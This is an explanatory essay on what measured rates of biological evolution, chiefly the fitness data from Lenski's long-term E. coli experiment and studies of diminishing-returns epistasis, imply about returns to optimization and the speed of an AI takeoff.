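# What measured rates of biological evolution say about returns to optimization in AI takeoff

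## What are returns to optimization, and how is evolution's speed measured?

Returns to optimization are the improvement gained for each added unit of search, selection or research effort. They matter to forecasts of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Forecasters have looked to biological evolution for evidence about these returns and reached three different conclusions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, describes a process that keeps speeding up: primitive cells took billions of years, the great changes of the Cambrian period tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* only hundreds of thousands. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that returns in the human lineage held steady or rose moderately, since the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*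 did not take ten times as long as the earlier step from the ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a blog post reprinted on the forum LessWrong, draws the opposite conclusion from the same history, arguing that evolution can improve its own mechanisms, such as mutation rates and mate choice, yet has not produced a "biological singularity".

The length of the takeoff depends on the returns to optimization. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) repeats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's classification of takeoffs by the clock time between human-level and superintelligent AI: decades to centuries is slow, months to years is moderate, and minutes to days is fast. On the rapid view, AI that automates AI research would compress years of progress into months or weeks. On the gradual view, a decade or more could pass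 between fully automated research and superintelligence, partly because better algorithms get harder to find.

### Mutation, selection and fitness

When an organism reproduces, it copies its genetic material, occasionally making errors called mutations. Most mutations are harmful or have no effect, but a few help their carriers reproduce faster. Offspring inherit these mutations, so the carriers make up a growing share of the population over many generations, a process called natural selection. A generation is one round of reproduction, which is a single division for a bacterium and takes about twenty-five years for a human.

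The best-known study of this is the Long-Term Evolution Experiment (LTEE), twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that the biologist Richard Lenski has kept evolving since 1988. According to National Geographic, scientists move a few drops from every flask into a fresh one each morning, where the bacteria face the same scarce food as the day before. The populations went through 50,000 generations in 25 years.

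Fitness is how fast a type reproduces in a given environment. In the LTEE, researchers measure it by letting evolved bacteria compete directly with a reference strain and taking the ratio of the two growth rates. The ancestor competing with itself scores 1, and a strain that grows 50% faster scores 1.5. The score applies only to the flask conditions and diet used in the experiment, and a strain that scores high there may do badly elsewhere.

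Population geneticists often use a second convention, in which the average member of the population has fitness 1 and the carrier of a helpful mutation has fitness 1 + *s*. Yudkowsky uses two standard results in this form. A new mutation with advantage *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading to the whole population, and if it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the population size. Smaller improvements are therefore less likely to spread and take longer when they do. In a population of 100,000 sexually reproducing animals, a mutation with a 3% advantage has about a 6% chance of spreading to every member, which takes about 768 generations. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance falls to about 0.6% and the time rises to nearly 7,700 generations.

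### Three shapes and three axes

Here *x* is the effort spent so far and *G* is the total improvement from it. Three simple formulas cover the disputed ways *G* could grow with *x*.

- **Diminishing returns:** *G* = √*x*. The first unit of effort brings 1, the second 0.41, the third 0.32.
- **Linear returns:** *G* = *x*. Every unit brings 1.
- **Accelerating returns:** *G* = *x*². The first unit brings 1, the second 3, the third 5.

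All three are power laws, *G* = *x*ᵇ, with the exponent *b* between zero and one, equal to one, or above one. *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships* (De Lisle and Svensson, 2025) also uses power laws to describe how evolutionary change builds up with time.

Diminishing returns can take several forms, and forecasters do not always say which one they mean. The curve √*x* keeps slowing but has no ceiling, while *x*/(1 + *x*) also slows but never gets past 1. The logarithm has no ceiling either, but each tenfold increase in effort adds only the same fixed amount, so further gains soon require impractical amounts of effort. Whether there is a ceiling can be tested, and the LTEE's website reports that a power law predicts the bacteria's later fitness better than a curve with a ceiling does.

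The shape also depends on what *x* measures. Kurzweil uses calendar time, which suits a forecast because people want to know the year. But 50,000 generations took the LTEE a quarter of a century and would take humans about 1.25 million years, so comparing species by calendar time largely compares how quickly they breed. The palaeontologist Philip Gingerich (2001), in *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process*, argues for generations as the natural unit of time. Selection acts on the variation in the present generation. Past generations affect it only through the genes and bodies that exist now, and future needs don't affect it at all.

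The number of generations still doesn't measure effort, because selection can be stronger or weaker in each one. Suppose two breeders each run a herd for ten generations, one breeding from the heaviest half of the animals and the other from the heaviest tenth. If weight follows the usual bell curve, the first breeder's chosen parents average 0.8 standard deviations above the herd, and the second's about 1.75. (A standard deviation is the typical distance of an individual from the average.) This gap between the selected parents and the whole population is called the selection differential. Adding it up over the generations gives a third axis, the amount of selection applied. The second breeder applies more than twice as much selection as the first over the same ten generations.

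Switching between these axes can change the shape of the curve. If each unit of selection brings the same gain but selection grows stronger over the generations, the trait will appear to accelerate when plotted against time. Yudkowsky thinks something like this happened to human ancestors, whose competition with each other came to depend increasingly on brains, so he expects the curve of returns on selection to lie below the curve of returns on time. If selection weakens instead, constant returns will look like a slowdown. The same problem arises in research, where spending takes the place of selection. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* would count steady AI progress as evidence against a takeoff if sustaining that progress required exponentially growing budgets.

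### Darwins and haldanes

Fossils and living animals do not come with a fitness score, so biologists measure the speed of change in a trait such as tooth length or height. Millimetres per million years would be a poor unit, because a millimetre is a great deal to a flea and nothing to an elephant. In 1949 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane proposed the *darwin*, which counts proportional change:

rate in darwins = ln(*x*₂/*x*₁) ÷ time in millions of years

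Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the average sizes at the start and the end, and ln is the natural logarithm. One darwin is a change by a factor of *e*, about 2.72, in a million years, so a doubling in the same time is 0.69 darwins. Haldane found that horses had evolved at about 0.04 darwins, or roughly 4% per million years.

The same proportional change over the same time gives the same number of darwins in a flea and an elephant. But Frozen Evolution's *Rate of Evolution of Quantitative Traits, Units* points out that rates for lengths and volumes are not directly comparable. An animal that grows 10% in every direction gains 33% in volume, so its rate in darwins is three times as high by volume as by length. Comparisons of skull volumes with tooth lengths have to allow for this.

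Haldane also remarked that if evolution depends on selection, the generation is a better unit of time than the year, and that the variation within a population is the raw material selection has to work with. Gingerich built a second unit on these remarks and named it the *haldane*:

rate in haldanes = (change in the average, in standard deviations) ÷ number of generations

Both the average and the standard deviation come from the logarithms of the measurements. Measuring volume instead of length increases the change and the standard deviation by the same factor, so the choice between them no longer distorts the rate.

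Gingerich uses human height to show how the units relate to the amount of selection. One generation averages 170.7 cm and the next 171.6 cm, a difference of 0.005 on the logarithmic scale. The standard deviation on that scale is 0.05, so height has changed by 0.1 standard deviations in one generation, or 0.1 haldanes. For selection to cause this change, the people who became parents would have to be taller than average by 0.01 on the same scale, which is somewhat under two centimetres. This assumes that heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that parents pass on, is 0.5, so that half of the parents' advantage reaches their children (0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005). Gingerich does not claim that selection made people taller, and allows that better food may explain all of the change.

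If a generation is twenty-five years, the same change is a rate of 200 darwins, five thousand times Haldane's figure for horses. The human rate spans a single generation and the horse rate spans millions of years. Gingerich warns that rates over different intervals are not directly comparable, so the ratio does not mean that people evolve five thousand times faster than horses.

### The choice of scale

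The vertical axis shows fitness, which is the number of times a type doubles divided by the number of times its ancestor doubles in the same period. If the ancestral bacterium has ample food and doubles four times, one founder leaves 16 descendants by the end of the day. A type with fitness 1.5 doubles six times and leaves 64, four times as many.

| Fitness | Doublings in a day | Descendants per founder | Multiple of the ancestor's |
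|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 64 | 4 |
| 2.0 | 8 | 256 | 16 |
| 2.5 | 10 | 1,024 | 64 |

Equal increases in fitness multiply the number of descendants by equal factors, so when a population's fitness rises linearly, its value in the last column rises exponentially.

Returns can even diminish on one scale while accelerating on the other. For example, a population might reach fitness 1.5 after 1,000 generations, 2.0 after 2,000 and 2.5 after 4,000. Its fitness gains slow from 0.5 per thousand generations to 0.25. Measured by the last column, its gains speed up, from 3 in the first thousand generations to 12 in the second and 24 per thousand after that.

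Chess programs pose the same difficulty. Yudkowsky notes that exponentially more computing power gives a fixed program roughly linear gains in Elo rating, which looks like diminishing returns. But each equal gain in Elo multiplies the program's odds of beating a given opponent by the same factor. Whether returns diminish therefore depends on the quantity measured, and a forecast should use the quantity it is trying to predict.

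### Reinvestment

So far the process making the improvements has stayed the same while its products got better. Reinvestment means using those improvements to make further improvement faster or better. Yudkowsky gives a deliberately naive example in which human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the engineers themselves ran on those computers, they would think twice as fast after the first doubling. The next doubling would then take 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and the entire infinite series would take 36 months.

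Yudkowsky does not believe the infinity, and the example relies on an unstated assumption that each doubling takes the same amount of thought. If each takes twice as much thought as the one before, the faster engineers only keep pace, and computers go on doubling every 18 months. If each takes three times as much, the intervals stretch to 27 months and then to more than 40. Progress therefore speeds up only if the gains from reinvestment outpace the rising difficulty. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* tries to find out whether they do in AI software research.

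If returns diminish steeply enough, reinvestment hardly speeds up growth. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy gives the example of a machine whose intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current intelligence. Although the machine keeps improving itself forever, its intelligence grows barely faster than linearly. Yudkowsky calls this kind of outcome an "intelligence fizzle". His other cases are a "combustion", where returns on reinvestment are just high enough to sustain steady exponential growth, and an "explosion", where they are far higher.

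In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky argues that evolution almost never uses its products to improve the process that makes them. New adaptations make others possible, so adaptations accumulate, and can do so at an increasing rate. But the procedure of mutation, recombination and selection stays the same, apart from rare events such as the origin of cells, DNA and sex. Human science has been similar, with knowledge building on knowledge while the brain stays as it was. An AI that rewrites its own design would have no such fixed layer, so the same curve of returns would produce a very different history over time. Yudkowsky recommends plotting optimization going in against product coming out, and leaving time off the graph.

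Other sources define recursive improvement more broadly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts genetic evolution as one form of it. Kurzweil describes a positive feedback in which the methods from one stage help create the next, and he doesn't distinguish better organisms from a better way of producing organisms. The argument in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* depends on evolution being a real case of reinvestment, because otherwise evolution's failure to explode would be weak evidence about AI. Much of the disagreement over what evolution implies for takeoff comes from this choice of definition, even before any measurements are considered.

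A fixed optimizer and a self-improving one also differ in which changes they try. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) describes biological mutations as small, random and approximately reversible, and replaces them in its model with a directed walk through possible programs. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) proves that evolution in its model goes faster when an agent searches among alternative improvements. It measures speed by the number of generations needed to bring a shortfall in growth below a set level. By this measure, a generation in which an agent compares a thousand designs counts the same as one in which a bacterium divides.

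## Do fitness gains level off in the longest evolution experiment?

According to Barrick, Deatherage and Lenski in *A Test of the Repeatability of Measurements of Relative Fitness*, the first question when Lenski began the LTEE was how long the bacteria could keep improving before they reached a limit. Researchers have measured fitness over 60,000 generations. The gains have shrunk to a small fraction of their early size but have not stopped, and a curve with no upper limit fits the measurements better than a curve with one.

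### How the experiment works

All twelve populations descend from a single strain of *E. coli* that reproduces only by dividing. Each lives in a flask with 10 ml of liquid and so little glucose that the bacteria use it up within a day. Each day a researcher moves one hundredth of the culture (0.1 ml) into 9.9 ml of fresh liquid. The transferred cells multiply 100-fold before the glucose runs out again, which takes about 6.6 generations (log₂ 100). A flask of the ancestral strain holds about 500 million cells at the end of the day, and about five million of them start the next day's population.

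*Daily Transfers, Archiving Populations, and Measuring Fitness in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (Barrick, Blount and colleagues, 2023) explains that Lenski kept glucose scarce to make complicated relationships between strains less likely to evolve. When glucose is scarce, the cells are sparse and release little waste for other cells to live on. In nature, a species may keep adapting just because the climate shifts and its competitors evolve. In the flasks, the environment stays almost constant apart from the daily cycle of plenty and hunger, so many biologists would expect the bacteria to run out of ways to improve.

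Every 75 days, or 500 generations, the researchers mix samples of each population with glycerol and freeze them at −80 °C. The bacteria can grow again after thawing, so researchers can put evolved bacteria in a flask with their ancestor, and can repeat old measurements decades later with better methods.

To tell the two competitors apart, the researchers use a harmless genetic marker. Six of the populations started from bacteria that cannot digest the sugar arabinose, and six from a mutant that can. The flasks contain no arabinose, so the difference doesn't affect growth there, but on a special plate one type forms red colonies and the other white. A researcher mixes an evolved population with an ancestor of the opposite colour, counts the colonies, lets the mixture grow for a day under the usual conditions, and counts again. The fitness ratio, written *w*, is then

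*w* = ln(growth of the evolved bacteria) ÷ ln(growth of the ancestor)

where growth is the final number of cells divided by the initial number. Suppose the evolved bacteria multiply 178-fold while the ancestor multiplies 21-fold. Then *w* = 5.18 ÷ 3.04 = 1.70, and a flask that began the day evenly mixed ends it with about 89% evolved cells.

Another laboratory got similar measurements. Barrick and colleagues at the University of Texas measured 30 samples from 2,000, 10,000 and 50,000 generations. Their results had a correlation of 0.83 with the values from Michigan State University, and neither laboratory's values were consistently higher.

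### A curve with a ceiling and a curve without

Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-term dynamics of adaptation in asexual populations*, used measurements from 41 points in the first 50,000 generations to compare two curves. Both slow down over time and both have two adjustable numbers. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, print the fitted versions, in which *t* is the number of generations:

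hyperbola: *w* = 1 + 0.7007*t*/(*t* + 4431)

power law: *w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)^0.0950

The hyperbola approaches a maximum fitness of 1.70, with half of the total gain of 0.70 coming in the first 4,431 generations. The power law has no upper limit.

| Generations | Fitness on the hyperbola | Fitness on the power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.13 | 1.19 |
| 2,000 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
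| 20,000 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| 40,000 | 1.63 | 1.66 |
| 50,000 | 1.64 | 1.70 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |

Over the first 50,000 generations, the hyperbola and the power law are never more than about 0.06 apart, so it took a long experiment to choose between them. The hyperbola runs below the power law at first, above it in the middle and below it again at the end. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski put the odds at about 30 million to one in favour of the power law. These odds only compare the two formulas, so they do not make the power law nearly certain. Some third curve might do better than either.

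Predicting later data is a harder test of a curve than fitting data already collected. The researchers fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations of data, then extended them to 50,000. The Long-Term Evolution Experiment's *What We've Learned about Evolution from the LTEE* reports that the power law predicted the later fitness accurately. The curve with a ceiling gave predictions that were consistently too low, so a forecaster relying on it in the experiment's ninth or tenth year would have put the ceiling in the wrong place.

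Returns still diminish steeply under the power law. Fitness rises by 0.26 in the first 2,000 generations, slightly more than the 0.24 it gains between generations 10,000 and 50,000. Once *t* is large, the 1 inside the bracket hardly matters, so each doubling of the time multiplies fitness by about 2^0.0950, or 1.068. A gain of about 7% therefore takes 10,000 generations starting from generation 10,000, and 40,000 starting from generation 40,000.

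On this curve, fitness is rising at a rate of 0.095 per thousand generations at generation 1,000 and 0.0032 at generation 50,000, about one thirtieth as fast. The bacteria would reach a fitness of 2 after about 286,000 generations, or nearly 120 years of uninterrupted daily transfers. Reaching a fitness of 4 would take more than 400 million generations.

How severe the slowdown looks depends on the scale, as with the invented population in the table of descendants above. If the bacteria had enough food for the ancestor to multiply 100-fold, a strain of fitness *w* would leave 100^(*w* − 1) times as many descendants as the ancestor. That is 2.4 times as many for the strain from generation 1,000 and about 25 times as many for the strain from generation 50,000. Measured by this ratio, improvement at 50,000 generations is a third as fast as at 1,000, whereas measured by fitness it is a thirtieth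 as fast. If the food lasts twice as long, so that the ancestor multiplies 10,000-fold, the ratio is squared, and improvement at 50,000 generations is more than three times as fast as at 1,000. The same bacteria therefore show diminishing returns in growth rate but would show accelerating returns in descendants if the food lasted long enough, which the glucose in the real flasks never does.

### The 2015 test

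By 2015 the experiment had produced bacteria that had not been used to fit either curve. Lenski and colleagues measured fitness in nine populations at 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 generations. Both curves predict small changes in fitness over this period, so the test required far more precise measurements than earlier ones.

The ancestor was no longer a useful competitor because, against bacteria with a fitness of 1.70, it would make up only about one cell in four hundred after three days, too few to count well. The researchers instead used a strain from generation 40,000, which was so evenly matched with the samples that the contests could run for three days, giving small differences time to build up. They ran 1,134 contests, about 40 for each of the 27 samples. Eight failed, and the researchers discarded another 13 with extreme results.

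| Interval (generations) | Measured gain | Power law | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 2.4% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 2.7% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 40,000 to 60,000 | 5.1% | 3.9% | 1.3% |

Average fitness rose in all nine populations in both intervals. The total gain was nearly four times what the hyperbola predicted, and exceeded even the 4.3% rise from the hyperbola's value at 40,000 generations to its ceiling. Someone could fit a new hyperbola with a higher ceiling to the longer data, but the earlier ceilings had also turned out too low.

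The power law did much better, though it also predicted too small a gain, 3.9% compared with the measured 5.1%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in thirty tries. Three of the nine populations were hypermutators, whose mutation rates had risen about 100-fold and which tend to improve faster. They don't account for the whole gap, because the other six still gained 4.7% on average. If the power law is wrong over this stretch, it overestimates how much the gains slow down.

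The test could not show whether the gains were still slowing. The power law predicts a gain 0.39 percentage points smaller in the second interval than in the first, but the populations gained 0.29 points more on average. Gains slowed in five populations and sped up in four. The average change has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about 0.8 points, twice the predicted slowdown, so the results are compatible with that slowdown, a steady rate or a slight acceleration. The evidence for diminishing returns comes from the full 50,000 generations, over which the gains clearly slowed.

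The average also leaves out three of the twelve populations. Two no longer form colonies that researchers can count reliably. The third has evolved the ability to eat citrate, a chemical in the flasks that the others can't use as food. This is the largest single innovation in the experiment, but the ancestor can't compete for citrate, so the usual fitness ratio would be misleading. The power law therefore describes only how populations get better at living on glucose.

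Even among the nine remaining populations, gains between 40,000 and 60,000 generations range from 2.5% to 7.6%, and the population that gained the least was also the least fit to begin with. A typical pair differs in fitness by several per cent. A smooth average curve therefore describes the twelve populations well as a group, but is less reliable for predicting the next 20,000 generations of any one of them.

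### What the fitness ratio measures

A higher ratio means that a strain competes better for a shared supply of glucose, not that it produces more cells from the glucose when grown alone. *The stagnation paradox* reports that evolved LTEE populations produce fewer cells than the ancestor when the two grow separately, partly because the evolved cells are larger. The evolved bacteria do grow faster. In NPR's *Bacterial competition in lab shows evolution never stops* (2013), Lenski gives doubling times of about an hour for the ancestor and around 40 minutes for bacteria from generation 50,000. But a forecaster who measured output in cell numbers would find that it had fallen.

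The lower cell numbers could also distort the ratio. If the evolved bacteria use more glucose for each new cell, the food runs out sooner and the ancestor completes fewer doublings. The ancestor's growth is the denominator of *w*, so reducing it pushes *w* up. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, construct a hypothetical case in which *w* keeps rising for this reason after another measure of fitness has levelled off. That measure is the difference between the two logarithms instead of their ratio, and it gives the evolved strain's advantage per day.

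Fink and Manhart then recalculated the LTEE data both ways. The two measures rank the twelve populations differently at almost every time point, and they give different populations as the fittest. But the power law fits better than the hyperbola with both measures, so the lack of an upper limit is not an artefact of the ratio.

Fink and Manhart's reanalysis makes the power law's advantage over the hyperbola look smaller. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski compared the curves with the average of all the populations and found correlations of 0.986 for the power law and 0.969 for the hyperbola. Fink and Manhart compared them with the individual populations and found 0.837 and 0.826. Most of the scatter comes from differences between populations and from measurement error, which neither curve is meant to explain. Because the difference in fit is so small, the successful predictions are better evidence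 for the power law than the odds of 30 million to one.

The advantage of a mutation can also depend on how common its carriers are. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* tested five mutations from the early LTEE, singly and in pairs, and found such effects throughout. Biologists had thought these mutations helped under all conditions. The standard assay starts with roughly equal numbers of the two competitors, but a new mutation starts with a single cell among millions, so the assay may misjudge the advantage it had when it first appeared. Fink and Manhart add that the starting mixtures moved further from equal numbers as the experiment went on, because researchers combine equal volumes and later populations have fewer cells per drop.

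These effects blur individual measurements, but they probably did not cause the long upward trend. Lenski and colleagues argue that if a mutation helps only by exploiting a cell's neighbours, there is no reason to expect it to help against a strain that lived tens of thousands of generations earlier. Their results with the 40,000-generation opponent also agreed well with the earlier results against the ancestor. The correlation between the fitness measured at 60,000 generations and the fitness expected from each population's own power law was 0.82.

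### A million years ahead

At 6.6 generations a day, a million years of transfers comes to roughly 2.5 billion generations. By then, fitness would still be 1.70 under the hyperbola but would reach 4.7 under the power law. Lenski told NPR that the bacteria might by that time double about every 20 minutes.

The two predictions roughly agree once the ancestor's slow start each day is counted. Without that delay, a strain growing 4.7 times as fast as an ancestor that doubles hourly would need to double in less than 13 minutes. According to Mauger (2025), in *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU*, the ancestor takes about an hour to begin growing in fresh liquid, while the evolved bacteria begin at once. Suppose the future strain also begins at once and doubles every 20 minutes. In an even mixture with the ancestor, it exhausts the glucose after about 7.6 doublings, or two and a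 half hours. By then the ancestor has doubled only about one and a half times. The ratio of 7.6 to 1.5 is about 5, close to the power law's figure.

Lenski noted that some bacteria double that fast in richer surroundings, so the extrapolation is physically possible. This counts in the power law's favour, because many curves without a ceiling soon lead to impossible values. But nobody has tested the curve anywhere near 2.5 billion generations, which is about 40,000 times as long as the period researchers have measured.

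A small change to the formula shows how uncertain the distant figure is. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski applied the power law to fitness itself, which starts at 1, whereas Fink and Manhart applied it to the gain in fitness, *w* − 1, which starts at 0. Their version has the form *G* = *x*ᵇ from the previous section. Fitted to the same 50,000 generations, it has an exponent of 0.30 instead of 0.095, so ten times as many generations roughly double the gain.

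Within the range of the data, the two versions give nearly the same fitness, 1.45 and 1.46 at 10,000 generations and 1.73 and 1.70 at 50,000. The measured gain from 40,000 to 60,000 generations was 5.1%. Fink and Manhart's fitted values give about 5.2%, and the original formula gives 3.9%. After 2.5 billion generations, however, their values give a fitness of about 20, compared with 4.7 from the original formula. By the same calculation as before, a strain with a fitness of 20 would have to double every 11 minutes.

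Knowing the mechanism would help to choose between these extrapolations. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski derived a power law from a model of how mutations compete and how their benefits shrink. But *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that a slowing fitness curve alone is weak evidence for any particular mechanism. The fitness data support continued improvement with diminishing returns over tens of thousands of generations, but they do not determine the exponent. A forecast that treats 0.095 or 0.30 from the LTEE as a constant of evolution relies on a number that depends on where the 1 appears in the formula.

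### Beyond 60,000 generations

The bacteria have kept evolving since the 2015 test. The experiment moved to Jeffrey Barrick's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin in 2022, and the team froze the 80,000-generation samples in August 2024. Barrick (2025) reports in *Return of the coli* that the experiment has since returned to Michigan State University, where researchers revived the populations and restarted the count at 82,000 generations on September 10, 2025. If nothing has interrupted the daily transfers, the populations should be at about 85,000 generations in December 2026.

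No fitness measurements from beyond 60,000 generations appear to have been published. The Barrick Lab's *80,000 Generations* says the team is "pretty sure" that fitness has reached a new high, but that the samples are in the freezer for future experiments.

Those samples would allow another test. Between 60,000 and 80,000 generations, the hyperbola predicts a fitness gain of 0.7%, the original power law predicts 2.8%, and Fink and Manhart's version predicts about 3.9%. In 2015, the average gain over 20,000 generations had a standard error of about half a percentage point. A repeat with the same precision could easily distinguish the hyperbola from the two power laws, and might just distinguish the power laws from each other.

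## Why do the gains shrink?

The gains in the LTEE could be shrinking because mutations help less in fitter bacteria, because the bacteria have used up the best mutations, or because useful mutations in separate lineages compete with each other. The cause matters for forecasting AI progress, because progress has a ceiling if improvements run out, but may not if they only keep getting smaller. Competition between lineages would hardly affect an inventor who can combine two good ideas. Several explanations fit the fitness curve about equally well, so biologists have also tested them by building mutants one by one, disrupting most of the genes in the genome and counting the mutations that spread.

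### From shrinking benefits to a power law

A mutation's effect often depends on the other mutations its carrier has, which biologists call epistasis. In diminishing-returns epistasis, a beneficial mutation helps less the fitter its carrier already is. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski derived the LTEE's power law from this pattern in 2013.

They started by assuming that benefits follow an exponential distribution, in which small benefits are common and large ones rare. If the average beneficial mutation raises fitness by 1%, for example, about one in 150 raises it by more than 5%. Each time a mutation with benefit *s* spreads through the whole population, the average benefit of the mutations still to come shrinks:

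new average = old average ÷ (1 + *gs*)

The constant *g* sets how strongly returns diminish. With *g* = 6 and a first benefit of 0.1, the average benefit falls to 1/1.6, or about 63%, of its original value. If the benefits of the mutations that spread shrink in the same proportion, the first four raise fitness by 10%, 6.3%, 4.5% and 3.6%.

Each of these mutations multiplies fitness *w* by 1 + *s*. When *s* is small, 1 + *gs* is close to (1 + *s*)^*g*, so the average benefit is proportional to *w*^(−*g*). With *g* = 6, a 12% rise in fitness roughly halves the average benefit.

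The time a mutation takes to spread is roughly proportional to 1/*s*, so the proportional gain per generation is proportional to *s* × *s*, or *s*². Halving the benefits therefore cuts the speed of adaptation to a quarter. If *c* is the proportional gain per generation at the start, then

(1/*w*) d*w*/d*t* = *c* *w*^(−2*g*)

and the solution is

*w* = (1 + 2*gct*)^(1/(2*g*))

This is the power law from the previous section, with an exponent of 1/(2*g*). *An Analysis of Fitness in Long-Term Asexual Evolution Experiments* (Wiser, 2015) gives *g* = 6.0 for the six populations that kept their low mutation rate, so their exponent is 0.083. The exponent of 0.0950 for all twelve populations corresponds to a *g* of about 5.3.

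The exponential distribution may be a poor assumption for badly adapted bacteria. *The Distribution of Fitness Effects of Beneficial Mutations in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* measured the benefits of mutations in another bacterium at different doses of an antibiotic. The benefits were consistent with an exponential distribution at low doses, where the unmutated strain grew well, but not at high doses, where it grew badly. The LTEE's ancestor was new to its flasks, so the assumption may be least reliable for the early generations, when most of the gains came.

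### Testing mutations in fitter bacteria

Researchers can test for diminishing returns by putting the same mutation into bacteria of different fitness. Khan and colleagues (2011) did this in *Negative Epistasis Between Beneficial Mutations in an Evolving Bacterial Population* by building all 32 combinations of the first five mutations that spread in one LTEE population. The larger the gain they expected from a combination, the further the actual gain fell short. By Wiser's count, three of the five mutations helped significantly less in fitter bacteria, one had almost no effect, and one helped more.

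Chou, Chiu and colleagues (2011), in *Diminishing Returns Epistasis Among Beneficial Mutations Decelerates Adaptation*, ran a similar test on a bacterium that can live on methanol. They replaced part of its metabolism with a pathway from another species, which cut its growth rate on methanol to a third. Eight populations of the engineered strain then evolved for 600 generations, and their fitness rose by 67% on average. The researchers took three mutations from one of the fittest descendants, treated its other six as a single fourth change, and built strains with all 16 combinations. Every change helped in every combination, but three of the four helped less in fitter bacteria.

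They also found that the gains shrank because several of the changes eased the same problem. The engineered cells made too much of the foreign protein, which lowered their fitness by about 14% and left many of them misshapen. Three of the changes reduced this fitness loss, and two of these each cut the share of misshapen cells by about two-thirds. If those two reduced the fitness loss in the same proportion, whichever came first would restore 9.4 percentage points and the other only 3.1, because there would be less left to restore.

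Chou and colleagues turned this into a model in which fitness is a benefit minus a cost, and each change multiplies both by fixed factors. Their model explained 97% of the variation in fitness among the combinations, compared with 64% for a model in which each change multiplies fitness directly.

In the benefit-and-cost model, the changes do not interact. Jaeger, Fitzgerald and Harms (2026) argue in *Epistasis* that biochemists should expect this. Epistasis measures how far the data depart from an assumed rule for combining mutations, so finding it shows that the rule is wrong, but not necessarily that the mutations physically affect each other. "Diminishing-returns epistasis" therefore describes a pattern whose cause may differ from case to case.

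Chou and colleagues count diminishing returns for seven of the ten mutations in the two 2011 experiments and increasing returns for two. (Their seven include four of Khan's five mutations, while Wiser counts three.) The effects of mutations within a single gene are less predictable. In an enzyme that protects bacteria from an antibiotic, the same mutation increases resistance in some versions of the enzyme and reduces it in others.

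### Bottlenecks and interactions

Bottlenecks in metabolism are another possible cause of diminishing returns. Johnson, Reddy and Desai (2023), in *Epistasis and evolution*, discuss a model in which a nutrient passes through two enzymes in turn. If nothing else limits it, the flow is

*J* = 1 ÷ (1/*E*₁ + 1/*E*₂)

where *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the activities of the two enzymes. With both at 1, the flow is 0.5. Doubling *E*₁ raises the flow by 33%, doubling it again adds 20%, and a third doubling adds 11%. But doubling *E*₂ at that point raises the flow by 80%, when it would have raised it by only 33% at the start. Improving one enzyme brings smaller and smaller returns while making it more worthwhile to improve the other. This might explain why a few mutations help more in fitter bacteria.

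Diminishing returns can also arise without any particular bottleneck. In a fit organism, more of the existing genes happen to work well together, so a mutation that affects many of their interactions can do more harm. Johnson and colleagues report that a model built on this idea predicts a power-law decline in the rate of adaptation. They also describe an experiment in which researchers built 875 of the 1,024 possible combinations of ten yeast mutations. About five to ten interactions with no common pattern were enough to make a mutation's benefit fall steadily as fitness rose.

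Fitter bacteria do not always adapt more slowly. When another team evolved four distantly related strains of *E. coli*, the fitter mutants within each strain adapted more slowly, but fitness did not predict which of the four strains would adapt fastest. The pattern seems to hold best among close relatives, such as successive generations of one LTEE population.

### Running out of useful mutations

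Even if mutations never interacted, the gains would shrink once the bacteria had used up the best ones. Couce, Limdi and colleagues measured how many useful mutations remained at different points in the LTEE (*Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, 2024). They inserted a piece of DNA at random places in the bacteria's genomes, usually disabling the gene it landed in. They then grew the mutants together under the experiment's usual conditions to see which ones spread. Their collections of mutants contained more than 100,000 different insertions and disrupted over 78% of the genes.

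In the ancestors, 0.9% of the insertions raised fitness by more than 3%, compared with 0.5% in bacteria from generation 50,000. Tests on bacteria from generations 2,000 and 15,000 showed that the share of beneficial insertions fell rapidly early in the experiment. Harmful insertions remained about as common.

The drop in the number of useful mutations cannot explain the whole slowdown. If the benefits had stayed the same size, halving the number of useful mutations would at most have halved the speed of adaptation, but the speed fell about thirtyfold after generation 1,000. This comparison is rough because insertions mostly break genes, so they leave out many mutations that could improve a gene.

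In another experiment on the LTEE, Wünsche and colleagues tracked beneficial mutations that arose naturally. The average benefit fell sharply as fitness rose. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the slowdown comes mainly from smaller benefits rather than fewer beneficial mutations.

However, smaller benefits do not prove that mutations interact. Mutations with large benefits tend to spread first, so the ones left are mostly small even if no mutation changes the effect of another. *The evolutionary origin of the universal distribution of mutation fitness effect* (Barlukova and Rouzine, 2021) shows mathematically that large adapting populations end up with an exponential distribution of benefits whatever distribution they start with. The distribution also gets steeper over time, so large benefits become rarer.

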